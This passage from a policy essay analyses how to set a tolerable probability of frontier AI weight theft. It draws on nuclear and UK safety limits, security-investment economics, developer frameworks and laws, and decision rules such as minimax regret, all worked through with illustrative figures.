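The requirement varies about a hundredfold across the rows, and nobody has evidence to show which row is right. In the illustrative loss scenarios earlier in the calculation, q is only 0.1%. At that value, a developer could lose its weights every year without exceeding the tolerance, so there would be no security requirement.

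An analyst who can't choose between values of q should average them before dividing. If 0.5%, 5% and 50% seem equally plausible, the average is 18.5% and the required p is about 0.14%. Calculating the required p for each value and then averaging the results gives about 2%. A developer that only just met that standard would run about 14 times the tolerated risk.

The number of operations is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 1 to 10 a year, as in the illustrative FAIR analysis, the requirement at a q of 5% ranges from 2% down to 0.2%. A regulator can avoid this uncertainty by limiting the annual probability of theft, here to 2%, and leaving the developer to show what that limit means for each operation.

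A tolerance for the whole industry also has to cover every developer with a dangerous model. If four developers shared the illustrative tolerance equally, each could accept only a 0.5% chance of theft a year, or about 0.13% per operation. But if one careless developer had the running example's 33% chance a year, its risk alone would be about 16 times the industry's tolerance.

### Where a tolerance could come from

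In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for power plants. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Americans have roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer.

These goals exclude sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring its risk. For deliberate attacks it uses a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their training, weapons and help from insiders. Mock attackers test each plant's defences at least once every three years. The nuclear industry, which has the best-known numerical safety goals, therefore handles attackers much as RAND does, by describing them and requiring a defence against them.

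The UK's Health and Safety Executive set broader limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as the most a worker should ordinarily face. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the upper limit and that level, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

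Limits on individual risk do little to prevent rare disasters. If a catastrophe killed one person in a hundred, an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 would give each person a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, well inside the British limit for the public. The Health and Safety Executive therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

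By that standard, the illustrative tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is lax. With q still at 5%, using 1 in 5,000 instead would cut the acceptable chance of theft from 2% to 0.4% a year. If the limit also fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a catastrophe that killed a million people would have a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, and no security test could show that a developer met that limit.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider similar limits for AI. They find thresholds based on risk more principled than thresholds based on model capabilities, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Siméon Campos and colleagues suggest turning a tolerance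 into paired thresholds, so that once a model reaches a given score on a dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a given standard. Both proposals still require someone to do the back-calculation, but an inspector doesn't have to repeat it for every model.

### What a developer would choose for itself

A company without an imposed tolerance might spend on security until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb analysed this rule in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) and found that a company should often spend no more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it expects without the extra security.

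A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Let E be the expected yearly loss before any extra spending, and suppose that spending z reduces it to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the money works. The company wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

E × e^(−kz) + z

The minimum is where kE × e^(−kz) = 1, so:

z = ln(kE) / k, and z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

The ratio z/E reaches its maximum of 1/e when kE equals e. Gordon and Loeb proved this bound for two families of curves, but Jan Willemson (2006) constructed a curve that fits their assumptions and for which the optimal spending is up to 50% of the expected loss.

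Suppose that every $20 million a year spent on security halves the developer's p, starting from the running example's 10%. In the earlier loss scenarios, a theft costs the developer about $540 million on average, and everyone together about $10.4 billion. All these figures are illustrative.

| Losses that count | Expected yearly loss before spending | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of success per operation |
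| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's | $216 million | $58 million | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | $4.2 billion | $143 million | 0.07% |

Meeting the 0.5% requirement would cost about $86 million a year. A developer that counted only its own losses would stop at $58 million. That is the right amount for the company's own interests, but the model omits most of the harm, which falls on outsiders. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added outsiders' losses and found that these losses could justify extra spending of up to 37% of the expected harm to outsiders.

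Legal liability could make the developer pay for some of that harm. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) argued that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. But victims would have to trace their losses to the stolen model.

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, discussed the same problem in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish thought that incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget and put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage to its competitors. The guess is rough, but any cost close to it would be far larger than the savings in the table's first row.

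### What company frameworks and laws require

None of five leading frameworks and laws derives its security requirement from a tolerated probability of theft. The five are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since July 2026 and still the newest version on 2 December, according to Anthropic), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers.

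| Document | Attacker | Security level | Controls | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Small teams up to top-tier states, depending on the model's abilities | Roughly SL4 at two thresholds, as advice to the industry | Examples only | None |
| OpenAI | No particular class | Its own "High" standard | Broad categories, such as access management | None |
| Google DeepMind | Only those implied by RAND's levels | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | None listed | None |
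| EU code | The developer chooses, but must include insiders and outside non-state attackers | None | A list, with equivalent substitutes allowed | None |
| SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | None | The developer describes its own | None |

Anthropic's policy comes closest to the back-calculation. It says the developer of an AI system that could automate research should make a "strong argument" that nobody, including teams backed by top-tier states, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through stolen weights. This standard limits the final harm, so a developer could meet it by lowering λ, p or q, but the policy doesn't define "significantly".

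The policy then suggests this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That looks too weak, because RAND's SL4 is meant to stop standard state operations, while SL5 is meant for top-priority ones. A state might well give top priority to stealing a model that could automate research. Reaching SL4 also doesn't guarantee meeting any requirement in the back-calculation table, since a system could stop "most" operations and still miss even the 5.6% requirement by a wide margin.

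These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 version attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. If developers share one risk tolerance, a single careless developer can use it all up, which partly supports this argument. That doesn't mean a careful developer's own weights need less protection, because the risk of theft from any developer adds to the total.

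Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, does not cover state attackers like those in the running example. The company's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also excludes about ten non-state groups with similar resources. A developer could therefore meet this standard whatever the value of p for the example's four state operations.

Anthropic once gave a reason that resembles the second step of the calculation. When it excluded more insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote in the policy's changelog that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) than from theft. In other words, it considered q low for that harm. This is a legitimate reason for a looser requirement, but a developer that relies on it should revisit it whenever a model gains a new dangerous ability.

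Verbal risk ratings don't show how much risk a developer will accept either. Anthropic's February report uses phrases such as "very low but not negligible", although Anthropic had said these reports "quantify risk". According to ai.rud.is, in August it raised the rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" while acknowledging that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change may have been sensible caution, but a reader can't tell what rating would have made the company stop.

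The documents also define catastrophe differently. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A theft is much more likely to lead to harm that meets SB 53's threshold than OpenAI's, so the same tolerance for risk would require far stricter security under SB 53's definition.

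SB 53 and the EU code would produce different evidence about thefts. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only once it has led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a spy agency quietly copying them. Developers that sign the EU code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about them. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

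### Proportionality and verification

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security. The study found that a successful regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

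The study also recommends proportionality, which means matching requirements to a company's level of risk and its capacity to comply. The back-calculation supports matching them to risk, since a developer whose model could do little harm has a low q and gets a looser limit, as under the EU code's exemption. But a start-up whose model is as dangerous as a large company's has the same acceptable probability of theft, and may need outside help to reach it.

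Mitch and colleagues sketch three regimes for AI developers and a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation.

| Approach | Main checks | Security | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that the government enforces | Inspections, quarterly risk reports, government attack tests | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws | Medium | Medium |
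| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | No formal regime | Low | Low |

Only the first aims to protect against states. Its attack tests are also the best available check on p for state operations, because government testers may have tools and intelligence that a hired red team lacks. But showing that p is no higher than the illustrative 0.5% would take about 600 independent operations without a theft, and 0.05% would take about 6,000. A regulator can use such tests to find weaknesses and reject poor defences, but not to certify that a developer meets a limit this low.

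American policy is still mostly voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could settle disputes like the one over whether Anthropic meets SL3.

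### Probability targets, fixed requirements and rankings

A probability target leaves the developer free to choose its controls and to replace an outdated one without waiting for a new rule. Anthropic found the alternative, specifying a list of controls for future levels of AI ability, "overly rigid". Under a target, the developer also gets no credit for adding a third layer that fails together with the first two. A target makes clear when security has to improve. If the expected number of operations doubled, the acceptable p would halve.

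But a developer can meet a probability target on paper by choosing favourable inputs. With the illustrative tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and four operations a year, a developer whose p is 5% fails if q is 5% and passes if q is 0.5%. The regulator would have no theft data to show that the lower figure was wrong. Setting q officially would prevent this, but the developer could still choose a favourable p.

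Inspectors can check fixed requirements directly, for example by testing the two-person approval rule or measuring outgoing traffic against the cap. These requirements don't depend on anyone's estimate of a state's intentions, and a developer can't avoid them by calculating a lower risk. But attackers also read the requirements, so a rule that hardens one route may send them to another, and a company may keep paying for a control that no longer helps.

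Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) use firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable, and probabilities for the wider range of risks. The researchers want the AI industry to do the same, but warn that firm guarantees about a model's behaviour are hard to give because nobody fully understands how models work. That obstacle is smaller for weight security. Storage systems and network links are ordinary engineering, so a developer can guarantee a limit on how fast data can leave a room.

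A more modest use of risk models is to rank controls without stating an absolute probability. The expected number of catastrophes a year is λ × p × q. If one control cuts p by half and another of equal cost cuts it by a third, the first is better whatever the values of λ and q, the two least certain numbers. Rankings become less reliable when controls affect different attackers. If one control stops criminals and the other stops states, the analyst needs to know how often each group attacks and how much harm each would do with the weights. A ranking also can't show when to stop buying controls.

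For now, the best arrangement is probably for regulators to enforce fixed requirements and use risk models to choose and revise them. Regulators could still publish the probability of theft they are aiming for. A target of 5% per operation would justify very different rules from a target of 0.05%, even if no test could confirm that either had been met. If government attack tests kept succeeding against developers that followed every rule, regulators would know the rules were too weak to meet their target.

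### Who should set the tolerance

At present, developers largely decide for themselves. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer judge whether the company's risk assessment and plans are adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. In February the company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", so it was judging benefits and risks for society as well as for itself.

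The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was another such judgement. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Delaying a product for security means giving up money, which is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the progress is enough.

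A developer has a conflict of interest when it sets the tolerance, because it collects the revenue while outsiders bear most of the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers and democratic deliberation, and describe a possible division of labour in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with the tolerance.

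Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival may accept a higher risk of theft to avoid slowing its own developers, although a theft would give the rival the same model. The government may also be one of the developer's customers. A catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say in how much risk to accept. An international agreement would give those countries a say, but would take years to negotiate. Until then, a legislature could at least set the maximum acceptable risk publicly and require the regulator to explain any change.

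The legislature would also have to decide who estimates q. With the illustrative tolerance fixed at 1 in 1,000, a developer may run a 20% chance of theft a year if the estimate is 0.5%, but only a 0.2% chance if it is 50%. Leaving the estimate to the developer would in effect let the developer set the requirement. The legislature could instead limit the probability of theft directly, at 2% a year for example, after hearing evidence about what a stolen model could do.

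## Whether precise probabilities matter when losses could be catastrophic

There is a simple argument for not refining the probability of theft at all:

1. The theft of a frontier model could cause a vast loss.
2. If the loss is vast, any plausible probability of theft justifies strong protection.
3. Refining the probability is therefore a waste of effort.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle is common in safety work. Under it, people who dismiss a catastrophic risk have a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it.

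But the principle is about when to take a risk seriously, not how much to spend on reducing it. One of Price's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Everyone knew a failure would be terrible, but whether the shuttle was safe enough to launch depended on which number was right.

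### When the number changes the decision

Let P be the annual probability of theft, L the average loss from a theft, r the share of the risk that a control removes, and C the control's yearly cost. The control saves r × P × L a year on average, so it is worth having if:

P > C / (rL)

The table applies this rule to controls that halve the risk. All the figures are illustrative, and the three lower losses come from the earlier loss scenarios.

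| Yearly cost of the control | Average loss from a theft | Worth having if P exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | 10% |
| $500 million | $55 billion | 1.8% |
| $500 million | $10.4 billion | 9.6% |
| $500 million | $540 million | Never |

The extreme inputs in the illustrative FAIR analysis gave annual probabilities from 2% to 98%. If a theft costs $1 trillion on average, the $500 million control is justified even at 2%, so the argument against refining P is sound. But a control could cost $50 billion if it also delayed the developer's research. That control would be justified only if P were above 10%, which is within the range, so the decision would depend on P.

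The possibility of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make L vast, because L is the average loss over all thefts. In the earlier scenarios, the worst case was a $5 trillion catastrophe, but the average loss to everyone was only $10.4 billion. At that average, even the decision about the $500 million control depends on where P falls in its range. If one theft in a hundred led to catastrophe, the average would be $55 billion and the control would be worth buying anywhere in the range. Better evidence about what happens after a theft could therefore be more useful than better evidence about P. A developer that counted only its own average loss of $540 million would never buy the control, because the control would be worth only $270 million to it even if theft were certain.

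### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker has the information first.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, and that the $50 billion control would halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss. P averages 16%, so the control saves $80 billion on average, a net gain of $30 billion, and the decision-maker should buy it. If the true value is 2%, though, the control saves only $10 billion, a net loss of $40 billion. If it is 30%, the control saves $150 billion, a net gain of $100 billion. Someone who knew the true value would buy the control only in the second case, for an average gain of $50 billion, so knowing P is worth the extra $20 billion.

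For the $500 million control, knowing P is worth nothing, because the decision-maker should buy it in both cases.

Real studies are less reliable. A study with an 80% chance of identifying the right value would be worth $6 billion, far more than a large programme of red-team exercises would cost. A study with a 60% chance would be worth nothing, because even if it pointed to 2%, P would average 13.2% and the decision-maker would still buy the control.

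### Weitzman's dismal theorem

As L grows, the threshold C/(rL) falls towards zero. If the average loss were infinite, any control that removed a share of it would be worth its cost, however small P was.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived a result of this kind, the "dismal theorem". It combines two ideas:

- People value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. In a standard economic model, the value of one more unit of consumption, called marginal utility, is c^(−η), where c is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. It rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
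- Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, not knowing its spread gives the forecast a fatter tail, in which the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size.

Marginal utility grows exponentially with the size of the disaster (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the disaster's probability shrinks more slowly than marginal utility grows. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite, no matter how much data the analyst has. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

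Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society values its own survival, and shows that expected marginal utility grows without limit as that value increases. In one of his examples, a catastrophe that ends life has a 0.5% chance of happening. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, society should be willing to pay 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. If it is worth 100 times, the same formulas give 33%. The result depends heavily on the value placed on survival, which nobody can measure.

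The theorem doesn't apply where something limits the total damage. A developer can't lose more than it is worth, so the theorem is irrelevant to a developer that counts only its own losses. It could matter to a government that counts harm to everyone.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replies that marginal utility can't be infinite. Consumption near zero usually means death, which is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. In his simple climate model with η = 2, expected marginal utility is 13 if warming has a thin-tailed distribution and infinite if it has a fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising at 10°C of warming, when consumption in the model has fallen by 91%, the two values are nearly equal, at about 12.6 for the thin tail and 12.8 for the fat one.

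Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, adds that with unlimited marginal utility, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely a collision with Earth was. The theorem also holds only if the tail is very fat. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found the tail too thin, unless people are more risk-averse than they normally appear. This is only weak evidence about new technologies, because none of those falls was a global catastrophe.

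His objection most relevant to weight theft is that the theorem does not include any policy. Preventing theft would not remove all of the tail risk if someone could cause the same catastrophe with a model they had trained themselves.

These replies refute the claim that society should spend almost everything on prevention. But L is still hard to estimate because, as Weitzman points out, a cap only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap. Nordhaus suggests including rarer and rarer events to see whether the best policy keeps changing. In the illustrative loss scenarios, leaving out the catastrophic attack raises the threshold for the $500 million control from 9.6% to about 19%, which would change the decision of someone who thought P was 15%.

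### Errors in very small probabilities

A developer might claim that its probability of theft is too small to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a claim is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility that the model is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, to the risk, which makes the total about 100 times the reported figure.

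Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. They also discuss a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion a year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years when two researchers found a gap in the safety argument. (Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion.)

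*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who claimed an even smaller risk, a probability below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Any realistic estimate of the chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger.

Allowing for the chance that the risk model is wrong hardly changes a large probability. In the running example, the illustrative annual probability of theft is 33%, and a 1% chance of such an error would change it by less than one percentage point. But suppose a developer with much better security claims 0.2% a year, and there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something that would make the true figure 33%. The overall probability is then 0.53%, more than twice the claim. Looking for an overlooked route to theft would therefore be more useful than calculating the 0.2% to another decimal place.

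A second, independent argument that theft is unlikely helps a lot, because if each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. For example, a developer could support its claim that attackers can't get in with a separate calculation of how slowly data can leave the building. These arguments are not fully independent if the same administrator account can defeat both the access controls and the limit on outgoing data.

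### Precaution and ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of "ruin", meaning total and irreversible loss such as human extinction. They treat the harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify the risk, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take it. They also argue that small risks accumulate. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined.

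Taleb and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear energy, because nuclear accidents at that scale are local and well studied. Critics object that such a principle would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's mistake kills one person and doesn't spread.

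Most of the illustrative loss scenarios would not end in ruin. A state that uses a stolen model for research does expensive but limited harm. The theft of a model that could help someone start an extremely deadly pandemic might lead to ruin. Even then, Taleb and colleagues don't think the threat of ruin justifies every preventive measure. They prefer removing the source of a threat to adding new interventions, and that preference would favour not training such a model over guarding it.

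It isn't obvious which risks belong in the category. Weitzman, who also worries about catastrophes, thinks genetically modified crops are much less dangerous than climate change, because countless genetic changes have already occurred in nature and natural selection has eliminated them. Disagreements like this are partly about probability, so applying the principle still requires estimating probabilities.

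The accumulation argument also holds only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly. If a risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. If every option carries some chance of ruin, treating ruin as infinitely bad makes them all equally bad. Strict security might slow a careful developer and leave a careless one in the lead, so a government choosing between strict and loose rules would have to compare the chance of ruin under each.

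### The costs of protection and competing risks

If tiny probabilities count, somebody can justify almost any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that the objection is generally reasonable, but thinks it has little relevance to AI because experts' estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues have another answer, for cases where nobody can suggest how an action would cause the disaster. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but not dropping it might too, so the two possibilities cancel out.

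For weight theft, the objection is weak against P, which is plausibly several percent or more now. It is stronger against the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, because that chance could be very small and a decision-maker could justify any budget by multiplying it by a large enough loss.

Security can also create risks of its own. Isolated networks and restricted access slow down everyone who works with a model, including the people who test it for dangerous behaviour. Suppose the $500 million control delayed this work enough to raise the chance of a separate $5 trillion accident by one percentage point a year. That would add $50 billion to its expected cost, and the threshold for P would rise from 0.1% to 10.1%, assuming that a theft would cost $1 trillion. (These figures are illustrative.)

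The effect on competition between states is harder to predict. A state that can't see how advanced its rival's models are may assume the worst and rush its own work. But if it can steal those models, it immediately becomes a close competitor, which leaves the leading developer less time for safety testing. The second effect seems more likely to outweigh the first when the stolen model can speed up AI research.

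Several catastrophic risks also compete for the same resources. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake to prevent every catastrophe that looks worth preventing on its own. In one example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, and preventing each costs 35%. But paying to prevent the first makes everyone poorer, so society would then give up only 33% of what is left to prevent the second. That is less than the 35% cost, so society does best by preventing just one.

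This applies only when the costs are large compared with the budget. Fifty billion dollars is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so the world could pay for weight security without becoming noticeably poorer. A developer that had to spend a third of its budget on SL5, as Ladish guessed, would have to give up much more of its other work, possibly including safety research. Martin and Pindyck also find an opposite effect. The threat of a second catastrophe raises the share society would give up to prevent the first from 33% to 40%, because it makes future consumption more valuable.

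Choosing between risks requires at least rough probabilities. Weitzman, for example, considers a climate cataclysm about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact over the next two centuries. His estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the climate cataclysm would still be more likely.

### Choosing without a single probability

RAND researchers developed a method called robust decision making, in which analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions instead of settling on one probability. The analysts find the conditions in which each plan does badly, and look for a plan that does acceptably under most of the combinations.

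Minimax regret is a more specific rule, under which the decision-maker chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given set of circumstances is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for those circumstances.

Suppose a government is choosing a security level for a developer, and a theft would cost $1 trillion on average. The table gives illustrative costs and annual probabilities of theft for three possible threats.

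| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost of security | $1 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Chance of theft if only criminals attack | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Chance of theft under standard state operations | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of theft under top-priority state operations | 60% | 30% | 5% |

Each total below is the expected loss from theft plus the cost of security, in billions of dollars a year, with the regret in brackets.

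| Threat | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals only | 3 (0) | 6 (3) | 50.5 (47.5) |
| Standard state operations | 201 (176) | 25 (0) | 55 (30) |
| Top-priority state operations | 601 (501) | 305 (205) | 100 (0) |
| Largest regret | 501 | 205 | 47.5 |

Minimax regret selects SL5. The government didn't have to say how likely each threat was, but it still had to estimate the chance of theft for each combination of threat and security level, and the average loss. The rule would select SL4 if the average loss were between about $27 billion and $370 billion, and SL3 if it were any lower, as with the earlier figure of $10.4 billion. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about AI risk in general, arguing that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs.

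The rule can also waste money. It selects SL5 even if the government is 99% sure that no state will make the theft a top priority. If the other two threats were equally likely, SL5 would then cost an average of about $35 billion a year more than SL4. SL5 has the lower average cost only if the chance of top-priority operations is above about 15%. The government could therefore ask its intelligence agencies whether the chance is clearly above or below 15%, which is easier to judge than the exact figure.

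Robust decision making also favours plans that can change. The developer could build SL4 now and start on the slowest parts of SL5, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, then finish the work if intelligence pointed to a top-priority operation. This would be cheaper than building SL5 immediately, but would work only if the warning came before the theft.
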